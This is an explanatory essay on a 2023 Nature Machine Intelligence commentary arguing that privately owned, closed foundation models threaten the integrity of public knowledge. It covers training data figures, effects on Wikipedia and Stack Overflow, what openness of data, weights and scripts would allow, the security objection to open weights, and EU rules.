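# Foundation models and the privatization of public knowledge: the argument of Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch

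## The 2023 commentary and what it argues

*Foundation models and the privatization of public knowledge* (2023), by Fabian Ferrari, José van Dijck and Antal van den Bosch, is a three-page commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It concerns foundation models, the large AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The authors argue that when private companies own these models and keep their workings closed, the integrity of public knowledge is at risk. They conclude that foundation models must become both open and public, and they insist that the two are different. They call a model open if it is available for detailed inspection and replication, and public if it is a utility accessible to all.

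Ferrari works on cultural AI, roughly the study of artificial intelligence from a humanities perspective, and van Dijck is a professor of media and digital society. Both are at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. Van den Bosch is a computational linguist, whose field both builds and studies language models. Two shorter texts also introduce their argument. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme in which van Dijck is a principal investigator, published a summary under the same title, *Foundation models and the privatization of public knowledge* (2023). Ferrari's chapter in *Governing the Digital Society* (2025) builds on the commentary and on a companion article by all three.

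### The occasion

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and within a few months it had 100 million users. In March 2023 the company released a stronger model, GPT-4, along with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Most of the report's 98 pages cover the model's abilities and risks. For example, GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers. Only a few sentences describe how OpenAI made the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it on publicly available and licensed data to predict the next piece of text in a document, then adjusted it using human feedback. Citing competition and safety, the company withheld further details of the architecture, including the model's size, as well as the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method.

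Researchers objected within days. In VICE's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, which provides open-source tools for machine learning, said it is hard for scientists to rely on results that outsiders cannot verify or replicate. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic pointed out that nobody could judge which biases the model had picked up from its training data without seeing that data. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the field had become competitive and that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so freely in its early years. Although competition is a good reason to keep technical details from rivals, it is a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator bound to secrecy. OpenAI itself announced plans to share further details with selected third parties.

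OpenAI had also changed since it began as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the major investor, and Fortune (2025) put its total investment at more than $13 billion since 2019. AlgoSoc's summary mentions both the capped-profit form and Microsoft's role.

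That description is now out of date. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, in October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission), and its owners now hold ordinary stock with uncapped returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the board. At the time of the change, it held 26% of the shares and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The commercial tie between OpenAI and Microsoft has since grown. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter to the end of September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

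### How a foundation model is made

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University study by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021). They define it as any model trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as a common base for others to build on. Language models such as GPT-4 are the commentary's main case.

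Developers start with text, much of it from Common Crawl, a web archive run by a nonprofit of the same name. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds over 300 billion pages, and Wikipedia, blogs and the European Union's website are among its most frequent sources. Developers remove poor pages and duplicates, and add collections they consider better, such as books. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

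The next step is pretraining. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, that have no useful values yet. Developers run text through the model, which predicts the next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the correct answer, and this makes training on so much text affordable. After billions of predictions, the weights encode much of the grammar, facts and patterns of argument in the text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and adapt it without seeing the original text.

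Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a smaller, more selective set of material. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training moves the weights toward the kind of answer they prefer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computation when a model is used. So a list of the web pages in a training set would explain less about a model today than it would have in 2020, which supports the commentary's demand for access to training procedures as well as data.

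Finally, the owner decides how other people may use the model. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two usual approaches. Some companies let anyone download and refine their models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface where customers send in text and see only the text that comes back.

### A figure that needs correcting

Ferrari's chapter puts the training text of an early version of ChatGPT at 45 terabytes, or around 300 billion words. Both numbers come from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where they measure different things. The 45 terabytes are the compressed text of Common Crawl from 2016 to 2019 before filtering. Filtering left 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of that, or about 400 billion tokens. The 300 billion are the tokens OpenAI trained the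 model on, drawn from five collections, some of which it used several times. At the usual rate of three English words to four tokens, 300 billion tokens are about 225 billion words.

A text of 300 billion words cannot take up 45 terabytes. That would be 150 bytes per word, and an English word takes about six, including the space.

| Collection | Share of training (rounded) | Tokens available | Passes through the collection |
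|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages collected by following links) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The slip does not weaken the commentary's argument, which depends on where the text came from and hardly at all on how much there was. The correct figures support the argument better. Wikipedia, which volunteers wrote, made up about 0.6% of the tokens OpenAI had collected but 3% of those used in training, about five times its original share. This was because the company sampled more often from the sources it rated more highly.

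The same table shows how much OpenAI was still willing to disclose in 2020, whereas it published no such table for GPT-4. Even in 2020 it withheld some material, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the two book collections have never been publicly released.

### The argument step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Companies build foundation models largely from publicly available material.
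2. The owners keep the models, and the way they made them, closed.
3. People, researchers among them, come to rely on the models for knowledge.
4. Reliance on models that outsiders cannot inspect, replicate or test endangers the integrity of public knowledge and gives the owners power.
5. So foundation models must become open and public.

AlgoSoc's summary includes the claim that the models are closed, the claim that this endangers the integrity of knowledge, and the conclusion. It qualifies the first claim by noting that some information about the datasets behind GPT-4 and Google's PaLM is available, though not their specific composition and sources. It also qualifies the second, stating that a lack of transparency "could hinder" inspection, replication and testing, and so "potentially" compromise public knowledge.

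The other steps are a reconstruction based on Ferrari's chapter. Ferrari writes there that the material is largely public, names Wikipedia among the sources, and adds that OpenAI also used licensed data. For GPT-4, "largely" is an inference from earlier models, because OpenAI disclosed that it used both public and licensed data but not in what proportions. The point about power comes from Ferrari's call for oversight to prevent a further concentration of "economic and cultural power" in a few providers.

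The summary leaves reliance on the models more implicit than any other step in the argument. It mentions the models' effect on knowledge production, which must assume some reliance, because a closed model that nobody used would pose no threat. In 2023 this was partly a forecast. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI for work and learning, and it was already changing how people get information. People can use a chatbot without relying on it much, for example if they ask it for a recipe or check its answers elsewhere. But the report also cites early evidence of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, which is closer to what the argument needs.

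Closure damages knowledge by removing the usual ways to catch errors in research that uses closed models. Suppose a political scientist uses a closed model to sort ten thousand newspaper articles by their stance on immigration and publishes the result. A colleague who doubts it cannot find out whether the training data included the articles or other people's judgments of them, or whether fine-tuning pushed the model toward one reading. If the company has since replaced the model, the colleague cannot even repeat the exercise.

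The GPT-4 report describes how OpenAI checked whether the questions it used to test the model had slipped into the training data. It found that parts of BIG-bench, a well-known collection of test tasks, had been included by accident, and it dropped those results. OpenAI was right to do this, but the check required access to the training set, so outside researchers had to take the company's word about which tests were contaminated and which were not.

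These examples support openness better than they support public provision. If the problem is that outsiders cannot check a model, letting them check it solves the problem, and the company can still own the model and charge for it. The conclusion that models should also be utilities depends on other considerations: that the public supplied much of the material (though it is disputed whether using it takes anything away from the public), that people depend on the product, or that its owners would keep too much power even if every file were published. The summary mostly leaves these considerations unstated.

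### Enclosure, and the remedies

AlgoSoc's summary does not use the word "enclosure", though it might seem to suit the argument. The word originally referred to the fencing of common land, and writers now use it for turning any shared resource into one whose owner can exclude others. In the debate about AI, it comes from writers making related arguments. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) argued that models trained on public data may degrade the "digital commons" they depend on, and that no process exists for returning value to the people who produced the data. The P2P Foundation, which promotes commons-based production, titled its wiki page on the paper *How Generative AI May Undermine and Enclose the Digital Commons*. The two arguments overlap, but Huang and Siddarth are concerned with the people who supply the data and may get nothing back, whereas AlgoSoc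 describes a danger to everyone who has to judge the models' output.

The remedies follow from that second concern. AlgoSoc lists transparency, technical safeguards, legal and regulatory measures, and better AI literacy among citizens, and it asks in particular that regulators and researchers get access to training procedures. The authors include literacy because they want a democratic understanding of how these technologies contribute to making knowledge. Ferrari's chapter gives examples of technical safeguards, such as stronger safety filters and digital watermarks that identify text or images as AI-generated. Ferrari also criticizes "AI transparency" as a slogan, arguing that a demand for it means little until someone specifies which parts of a model should be open to inspection, and by whom.

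A government could adopt all four remedies and still leave every foundation model privately owned. Only the legal measures could plausibly go further, since states have long required private water and electricity suppliers to provide universal service.

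## Whether public knowledge is being privatized

The obvious objection to the word "privatization" is that nobody has lost anything, whereas villagers lost their pasture when a landowner fenced a common. Knowledge is a standard example of what economists call a non-rival good, which one person can use without leaving less for others. If OpenAI trains a model on the Wikipedia article about the North Sea flood of 1953, anyone can still read, copy or correct the article.

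Critics of the AI companies, such as Huang and Siddarth, concede that digital goods are non-rival and that people who use the models gain from them. Hédoin's (2026) economic essay *On the Production and Dissemination of Knowledge in the AI Era* starts from the same premise. The commentary seems to have drawn no published reply, so the objections come from writers who discuss its premises independently.

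A non-rival good can still be excludable, meaning that its owner can shut people out of it. A million people can watch a film on a streaming service at once, for example, but only if they subscribe. So "privatization" might mean that a company takes the source text, or that it shuts others out of the model it made from the text. It might also mean that the company weakens the commons by drawing away readers and contributors, or that it controls what outsiders can check.

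### Taking the text

Wikipedia's license lets anyone reuse an article, including for profit, on conditions such as sharing adapted versions on the same terms. The editors who wrote about the flood gave that permission in advance. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a white paper for the Swiss Wikimedia association, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) admit that by the original logic of free knowledge, training models for hundreds of millions of users should count as a success. They also report a widespread feeling that the companies have broken a social contract by reusing the material on a huge scale and giving little back. This complaint about fairness may be justified, but the article is still as public as before.

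The word "privatization" fits copyrighted material even less well, because that material was already private property. Ferrari (2024), in *The age of digital democracy*, criticizes the big technology companies for disregarding the work of copyright holders. A company that trains on a copyrighted novel without paying may wrong the novelist, but it does the opposite of privatizing the novel, because it treats private property as if it were public.

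Each use of a server leaves less capacity for others, which isn't true of text. According to Tarkowski and Valdelli, the bandwidth that people and machines use to download Wikimedia content has grown 50% since January 2024, mostly because automated programs copy files from its media library. Bots account for about 35% of traffic but 65% of the requests that cost most to serve. Pew Research Center puts bot traffic on Wikipedia at more than 88 billion page views in 2025. Wikimedia is a charity and pays for this largely out of donations. Charging heavy users could solve the problem, and Wikimedia has sold them a service since 2021, with Google as its first customer.

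### Shutting people out of the model

Access to the model is easier to restrict than access to the article, because the model's owner can withhold the weights even though copying them would cost little. Hédoin fears that AI companies will turn knowledge in general into a "club good", which people pay to access and can then use as much as they like. The term is slightly inexact, because every answer uses computing power and companies limit how much a subscriber can ask for.

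Hédoin sees a precedent in academic publishing. Researchers write articles and review one another's work without payment from the publisher. Their universities pay their salaries, then pay again to subscribe to the journals. Hardly any researchers can opt out, because universities judge candidates by their publications. The major publishers earn operating margins of 25% to 40%. According to Hédoin, AI companies likewise get most of their raw material without paying the people who produced it, and sell access to users who find it increasingly hard to leave.

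Hédoin sees limits to the comparison. AI companies add much more to the material than publishers do, at much higher cost, and they have yet to show that the business is profitable. Universities could in principle take over the journals, because they already pay the authors and reviewers. Hédoin sees no such solution for AI, whose developers probably need to exclude people who don't pay to recover their costs. The essay therefore proposes leaving the models private and taxing AI companies' profits, possibly to fund a basic income.

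Another difference, more important for the flood article, is that a university that cancels a journal may lose access to its contents, whereas someone who cannot afford a chatbot can still read about the flood on Wikipedia. That person cannot ask the chatbot follow-up questions or have it compare the article with fifty other sources in a minute. This is a real loss, but of a service that did not exist until a company built it. "Privatization" would fit better if models produced new knowledge and their owners kept it to themselves, but a proof that a model finds and its owner publishes is as public as any other proof.

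Ferrari also uses "privatization" in another sense. States paid for much of the research, the open datasets and the early internet that made ChatGPT possible, and a company now owns the result. Ferrari's 2025 chapter gives a similar example from private research: Google published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built on it for models that it then kept closed. This is a reasonable argument for giving the public a share of the proceeds, but a weaker one for the claim that the public has lost what it paid for. A company can use a public resource without closing it to others, as trucking companies do with public roads.

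The price of a closed model partly determines how many people it shuts out. Hédoin observes that AI companies now provide less use for the same payment, and that the top subscriptions cost around $200 a month, compared with about $25 for the cheapest. Hédoin expects prices to rise further once businesses depend on the models. The research group Epoch AI (2026) found the opposite trend in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. By its estimate, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

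Both can be right, because Epoch AI holds the level of ability fixed while Hédoin is thinking of people who want the best model available. If so, price mainly keeps people from using the newest models, and only for a while. Many people pay nothing because the companies also offer free versions. But companies can withdraw these versions at any time, unlike the license on a published Wikipedia article, which is irrevocable. A company can also refuse to sell access at any price. Hédoin cites Anthropic's decision, on security grounds, not to release its model Mythos to the public, and objects to leaving such choices to private companies, even well-intentioned ones.

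### Drawing people away from the commons

Huang and Siddarth are more concerned with what happens to the article afterwards. People who get their answers from a model have less reason to visit the sites those answers came from, and some of the missing visitors would have become contributors. The commons that the models learned from then stops growing or decays. This is the "paradox of reuse", in which fewer people visit a source the more widely others reuse it. A student who asks a chatbot how many people died in the flood never sees the article's edit button or donation banner.

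Wikipedia has lost readers. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that human page views across all its language editions fell by an average of 8% in 2025, and by 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. May 2026, with 12.4 billion views, was the lowest month since the count began in 2015. The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, reports that Wikimedia's annual page views fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83%. If the two sources count the same views, an 8% fall in 2025 implies about 192 billion views in 2024, so nearly all of the net loss between 2016 and 2025 came in the final year.

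That timing fits AI as a cause, but some of the change may come from how visitors are counted. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* explains that bots have become better at passing for human visitors, so the figures depend on how well Wikimedia can tell them apart. The Wikimedia Foundation blames social media as well as AI. Google also began showing Wikipedia's content directly in its search results in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT.

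Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, tried to isolate the effect of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. Search traffic to the English Wikipedia was lower than they would have expected without the summaries, even though the summaries often cite Wikipedia and could have sent it more readers. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, gives the drop in search referrals as about 5% and reports that Google disputes the measure. The effect on searches that produced a summary was probably larger, since the data also cover other search engines, readers outside the United States and searches for which Google showed no summary.

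The Foundation expects further losses. One target in its annual plan, according to a guide in The Signpost, is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December.

Still, an encyclopedia can lose readers without getting worse. The harm comes if contributors and donors leave too, and there is little evidence of this at Wikipedia. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the Foundation warns only that fewer volunteers "may grow and enrich the content". Tarkowski and Valdelli list a decline in editing among the more hypothetical effects. They add that nobody has precisely measured how much Wikipedia gained from search engines.

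Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, is a better test because every post there is a contribution. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those sites. Users' ratings of posts did not change significantly, which suggests that the site lost more than trivial questions.

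An answer on Stack Overflow stays available to the next person with the same problem, whereas only the user and the company have a record of a chatbot's answer. Knowledge that would have entered the commons no longer does, although nobody has taken anything out of it. Of the effects on the commons, this one comes closest to privatization in the ordinary sense.

### Controlling what can be checked

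AlgoSoc's summary bases its argument on inspection, replication and testing, and non-rivalry does not rebut that argument. Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of the flood article, along with its sources and the editors' arguments about it. If a chatbot gives the wrong number of deaths, a reader can look up the right number, but cannot find out whether the error came from an old version of the article, from another source or from the model itself.

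In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) work out what this means for research. They offer a framework but no new experiment, and describe three problems with closed models.

The versioning problem is that a closed model can change while keeping the same name. Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch cite a test of whether models could identify prime numbers, in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% from March to June 2023. OpenAI has since retired both of the GPT-3.5 versions involved, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

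Researchers also cannot tell which part of a product they are testing. A chatbot combines a language model with hidden instructions, filters, often web search and sometimes other tools. If it describes the flood correctly, the facts may have come from its training or from a web search a second earlier.

The third problem is that a closed product usually returns only text, while many tests need the probabilities that the model assigns to different words. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model with some grasp of the physical world should assign a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", even if neither is its top choice, but a researcher who sees only the top choice cannot check this. Missing probabilities could also be dangerous in medical diagnosis, where a doctor needs to know how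 confident the model is. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem, because it cannot directly read its own probabilities.

The conclusions of Michaelov and colleagues depend on what the researcher wants to do:

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that people can verify, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
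| Measure how well a model performs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain a model's behavior from its outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal workings | No | Sometimes |

"Only in principle" means the company would have to cooperate. It could, for example, let researchers choose an exact version and promise to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does so with adequate assurances. They also accept that some research needs closed models, because anyone studying how chatbots affect people has to study the chatbots people use. Open weights alone would not show what a model had learned from the flood article, because finding that out often requires the training data as well.

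Michaelov and colleagues do not estimate how many published findings are wrong for these reasons. Most may be right, but readers have trouble telling which ones are, and that is a problem for the integrity of public knowledge even if few are wrong.

Researchers have lost some access to closed models, though one could argue that the public never had the right to inspect GPT-4 and so cannot have lost it. The original GPT-3 gave researchers probabilities for words they chose. Michaelov and colleagues know of hardly any closed models that have done this, and of none that do so today.

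### Power at three layers

Understanding the commentary's concern with power requires looking beyond one company and one model. Ferrari divides generative AI into three layers. The top layer consists of the applications people use, such as ChatGPT. The middle layer consists of foundation models, such as GPT-4, and the bottom layer is the computing infrastructure, the data centers and specialized chips that train and run the models. The 2025 chapter compares the layers to a tree, with the models as its trunk.

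Suppose a small company sells schools a history tutor that answers questions about the flood, and pays OpenAI for the model behind it. OpenAI can raise the price, change the model or restrict what the tutor may do, which is why Ferrari calls it a gatekeeper. OpenAI also depends on data centers. Ferrari argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate that layer because they started early and because a worldwide network of data centers costs so much to build. Their users also generate data that helps them improve their services. *Foundation models are platform models* (2024) likewise concludes that the technology strengthens the big companies' hold, partly because customers who have built on one model find it hard to leave.

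The top layer looks more competitive because, as Lawfare notes, developers of all sizes produce AI applications. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, industry made nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Universities and governments have fallen far behind, but the percentage doesn't show that a handful of companies dominate, because it could be the same with fifty evenly matched companies.

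Open-weight models limit the gatekeepers' power. The best of them, which are Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed models. If the history tutor runs well enough on one of these, its maker can keep a copy and no longer depend on OpenAI's prices. Falling prices also help the tutor's maker, but they don't make closed models easier to inspect.

Even when a large model's weights can be downloaded, running it takes hardware that few schools or small companies own. Researchers are a little better off because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar European service let them examine the internal workings of widely used open-weight models for free. The maker of the history tutor would probably have to rent computers, quite possibly from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

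## What it means for a model to be open

In their commentary, Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch call for models that outsiders can inspect and replicate, but its three pages left little room to explain what inspectors should be able to see. They took up that question in a longer article, *Observe, inspect, modify* (November 2023), where they name three conditions for overseeing generative AI.

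Observability means that outsiders can see who owns which model, and which products and data centers it is tied to. Inspectability means that they can examine the technical parts of a model. Modifiability means that someone can change the model in response, for example by adding stronger safety filters. Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch say that the three conditions only work together. A regulator who inspects a school's history tutor without knowing that it runs on GPT-4 will examine the wrong system, and finding a fault in GPT-4 achieves little if the regulator cannot get it changed.

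Ferrari's chapter in *Governing the Digital Society* compares this with the regulation of genetically modified crops. Officials needed an agreed label and a standard detection test before they could trace modified seeds from farm to table. AI regulators likewise have to define what they are regulating, because a rule that covers only chatbots would miss the models they run on.

### Why "transparency" is too vague

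Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch distrust the word "transparency" partly because it seems to describe a state that either exists or doesn't. *Observe, inspect, modify* instead asks how far outsiders can observe, inspect or modify a system, because the answer is a matter of degree and changes with each new version.

Companies can also claim transparency by publishing documents that disclose very little. Many publish "model cards", which are supposed to describe a model's training data, biases and ethical risks. Ferrari notes that researchers and American senators criticized cards from OpenAI and Meta for leaving out too much, possibly on purpose.

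The three authors complained in Utrecht University's *UU researchers advise government on regulation of ChatGPT and other generative AI* that European lawmakers had not specified which technical details companies must make accessible, or to whom. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) raise much the same questions about what companies should publish in their reports, for whom, and to inform which decisions.

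Ferrari borrows a scale from the AI researcher Irene Solaiman that runs from fully closed to fully open. The levels in between are, in order, staged release, where a developer widens access gradually; access to a model on the developer's own servers, directly or through an API; and downloadable models. The scale improves on "open or closed", but it mostly describes how people can use a model. Two downloadable models can differ greatly in what their developers reveal about how the models were made.

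### The five layers

Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch divide a foundation model into five layers of information. Suppose an investigator wants to know why a chatbot gave the wrong number of deaths for the North Sea flood of 1953.

| Layer | Form | What it could reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, images or video | Whether the wrong number appears in the sources, and how often | Whether those sources caused the error |
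| Fine-tuning data | Sample dialogues and labels | What kind of answer the developer encouraged | How that affected answers about floods |
| Architecture | A configuration file | The model's design and size | Anything the model learned |
| Weights | A very large file of numbers | How this exact version behaves, and how probable it makes other answers | Where the wrong number came from |
| Scripts | Computer code | How the developer ran the training, and how the software picks each word | What the training produced |

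One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,700 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, so the investigator would search it with software instead. Even a search that finds no match would be useful, because a number that appears nowhere in the text was probably generated by the model rather than reproduced from its training data.

People can read much of the fine-tuning data. Google disclosed the databases it used to adapt its PaLM model for medicine, including more than 200,000 sets of medical questions and answers. A doctor could check whether those answers are out of date. Knowing the architecture would help someone estimate the model's running costs and energy use, but it would not help with the flood.

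People can't make sense of the weights by reading them, but anyone who has them can run the same version of the model again years later. Ferrari sees "no reason to modify" them, because changing the numbers by hand would probably harm the model. That is true of editing by hand, but fine-tuning also changes the weights. A school can use it to adapt a model to its lessons, and a criminal can use it to remove the model's safeguards.

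The scripts might reveal a more mundane cause. Chatbots often choose partly at random among likely words, so the model may have assigned the highest probability to the right number and the software picked another.

The commentary's definition of "open" combines two aims, replicating a model and testing it, which require different layers. Replicating a model requires the data, the architecture, the scripts and a great deal of computing power, but not the weights, because training produces them. Testing an existing model requires the weights and enough code to run them. A company that releases only the weights therefore lets others test its model but not replicate it.

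### Three models compared

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. BigScience, an international collaboration of researchers, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022. BLOOM has 176 billion weights.

| Layer | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld | Largely documented, much of it available |
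| Fine-tuning data | Withheld | Withheld | Published for BLOOMZ, the fine-tuned version |
| Architecture | Only that it is a Transformer | Published | Published |
| Weights | Withheld | Published | Published |
| Scripts | Code for using the API | Code for running the model, but not the full training code | Published |

The investigator can do little more with GPT-4 than ask about the flood again. With DeepSeek-R1, they can ask an unchanging version the question a thousand times and measure the probability it assigns to each number. Only BLOOM also allows them to search its training text, though the public collection is incomplete. Meta's first LLaMA model falls between DeepSeek-R1 and BLOOM in openness, because Meta named its data sources but, as Ferrari notes of such models, did not fully explain how it selected and processed the text.

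BLOOM's openness has practical limits. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 350 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary computer, and replicating it would require a supercomputer. BLOOM allows the most thorough inspection, but it is far weaker than current models and few people now rely on it. Apertus, a newer public model from Switzerland, is comparably open.

### The security objection

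In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release. A developer that finds a flaw in a model on its own servers can repair or withdraw the model. After a release, copies stay in circulation and nobody has to install the repair. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can also disable the safeguards or fine-tune the model to do new kinds of harm, such as helping to make biological weapons.

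They accepted that openness had done more good than harm so far, and thought the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the most extreme risks. Publishing ordinary software tends to help its defenders, because many people find and fix the bugs. They expected publishing advanced AI models to help attackers more than defenders, because the models' flaws take longer to find and are harder to fix. They proposed "structured access" instead, in which researchers and auditors get the access they need for a particular purpose while the developer keeps the weights.

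Ferrari concedes part of this, writing that an open model without adequate safety measures may be no better than a closed one with robust controls. The example is Alpaca, a model that Stanford University researchers took offline over safety concerns. They took down a public demonstration, but their data and code remained available, which rather supports Seger and colleagues' point about recalling a release.

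Since 2023, developers have released much stronger models. Open-weight models now follow closed ones so closely that a company may gain only a few months by withholding a dangerous model, though that may be enough time to repair vulnerable software.

The current American debate is largely about who makes the open models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models, so they are not opposed to openness in general.

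The security objection applies mainly to the weights. A list of training sources would do little to help a criminal remove a model's safeguards, and a regulator can examine the weights without publishing them. The objection therefore does little to weaken the commentary's demand for access to training data and procedures, though it would defeat a demand to publish every model in full.

### Trade secrets

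OpenAI's appeal to competition is plausible, since a good mix of training data is expensive to work out and competitors could copy it for much less. Companies also have a legal motive, because a list of sources can become evidence in a copyright suit. Anthropic settled one such suit for $1.5 billion. Although this risk gives companies a good reason to keep their sources secret, it doesn't justify the public letting them do so.

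Some companies disclose far more than others. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on whether they disclose each of 100 items of information. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave IBM 95 points. It also found that AI21 Labs had stopped disclosing how much computation it used for training, which it had revealed in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it. IBM's score shows that extensive disclosure is possible, but the same disclosure might still put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because IBM sells mostly to other businesses and does not compete to build the most capable model.

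### What inspection cannot do

Someone could have access to all five layers and still not know why the chatbot got the flood wrong. A researcher might have to retrain the model without a particular web page to test whether that page caused the error. Researchers can sometimes trace an error through the weights, but the methods are immature.

The commentary's argument doesn't require a full explanation of how a model works, because people can often check whether something is reliable before they understand it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its effects, but they needed the drug to stay the same from one trial to the next. Likewise, for many scientific purposes, a fixed version of a model that outsiders may test freely is more useful than a vast archive of training text, although researchers still need the archive to check whether the model was trained on the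 test questions.

People can know about a fault and still be unable to do anything about it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs ways to challenge companies' decisions. This requires independent information, the ability to organize, and a division of power so that the company does not judge its own case. They are skeptical of consultations run by companies. When Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, for example, the company chose both the participants and the question.

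The condition of modifiability requires that someone can get a model changed, but it leaves open who may demand the change. Ferrari's chapter assigns most changes to developers, some to users, and enforcement to regulators. A teacher who finds that a model distorts the history of a flood would still have to persuade one of these groups to act.

### Existential risk and democratic control

Ferrari ends the chapter by attacking the idea that AI might destroy humanity. If people see AI systems as existential risks, Ferrari writes, "their right to exist precludes democratic negotiation". The sentence is hard to interpret, but Ferrari seems to mean that citizens can bargain over an object with parts but not over a mysterious, unstoppable force. Ferrari adds that companies often use talk of superintelligence to influence policymakers.

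Seger and colleagues are a counterexample. They call for democratic oversight of AI development because they worry about extreme risks, which they define as significant physical harm or disruption of key functions of society. They want governments to enforce safety measures through liability law, licenses and fines. Extinction would be worse than anything in their definition, which is a reason for more public control. Ferrari's own example of aircraft also supports public control. Regulators must approve an aircraft's components before it can enter the market, and they are so strict because crashes kill people.

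A weaker version of Ferrari's claim is more convincing. Fear of catastrophe can shift decisions to small groups of experts and company staff, who then have a respectable reason to withhold information from everyone else. It can also draw attention away from ordinary failures, such as a wrong date in a history lesson. Whether this happens depends on who gets the power to inspect and decide, which would still be unsettled if people stopped discussing severe risk.

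### What outsiders can see in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act now gives a public authority some of the access that the authors wanted. Since August 2025, it has imposed duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", its term for foundation models. AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* lists the basic ones: technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

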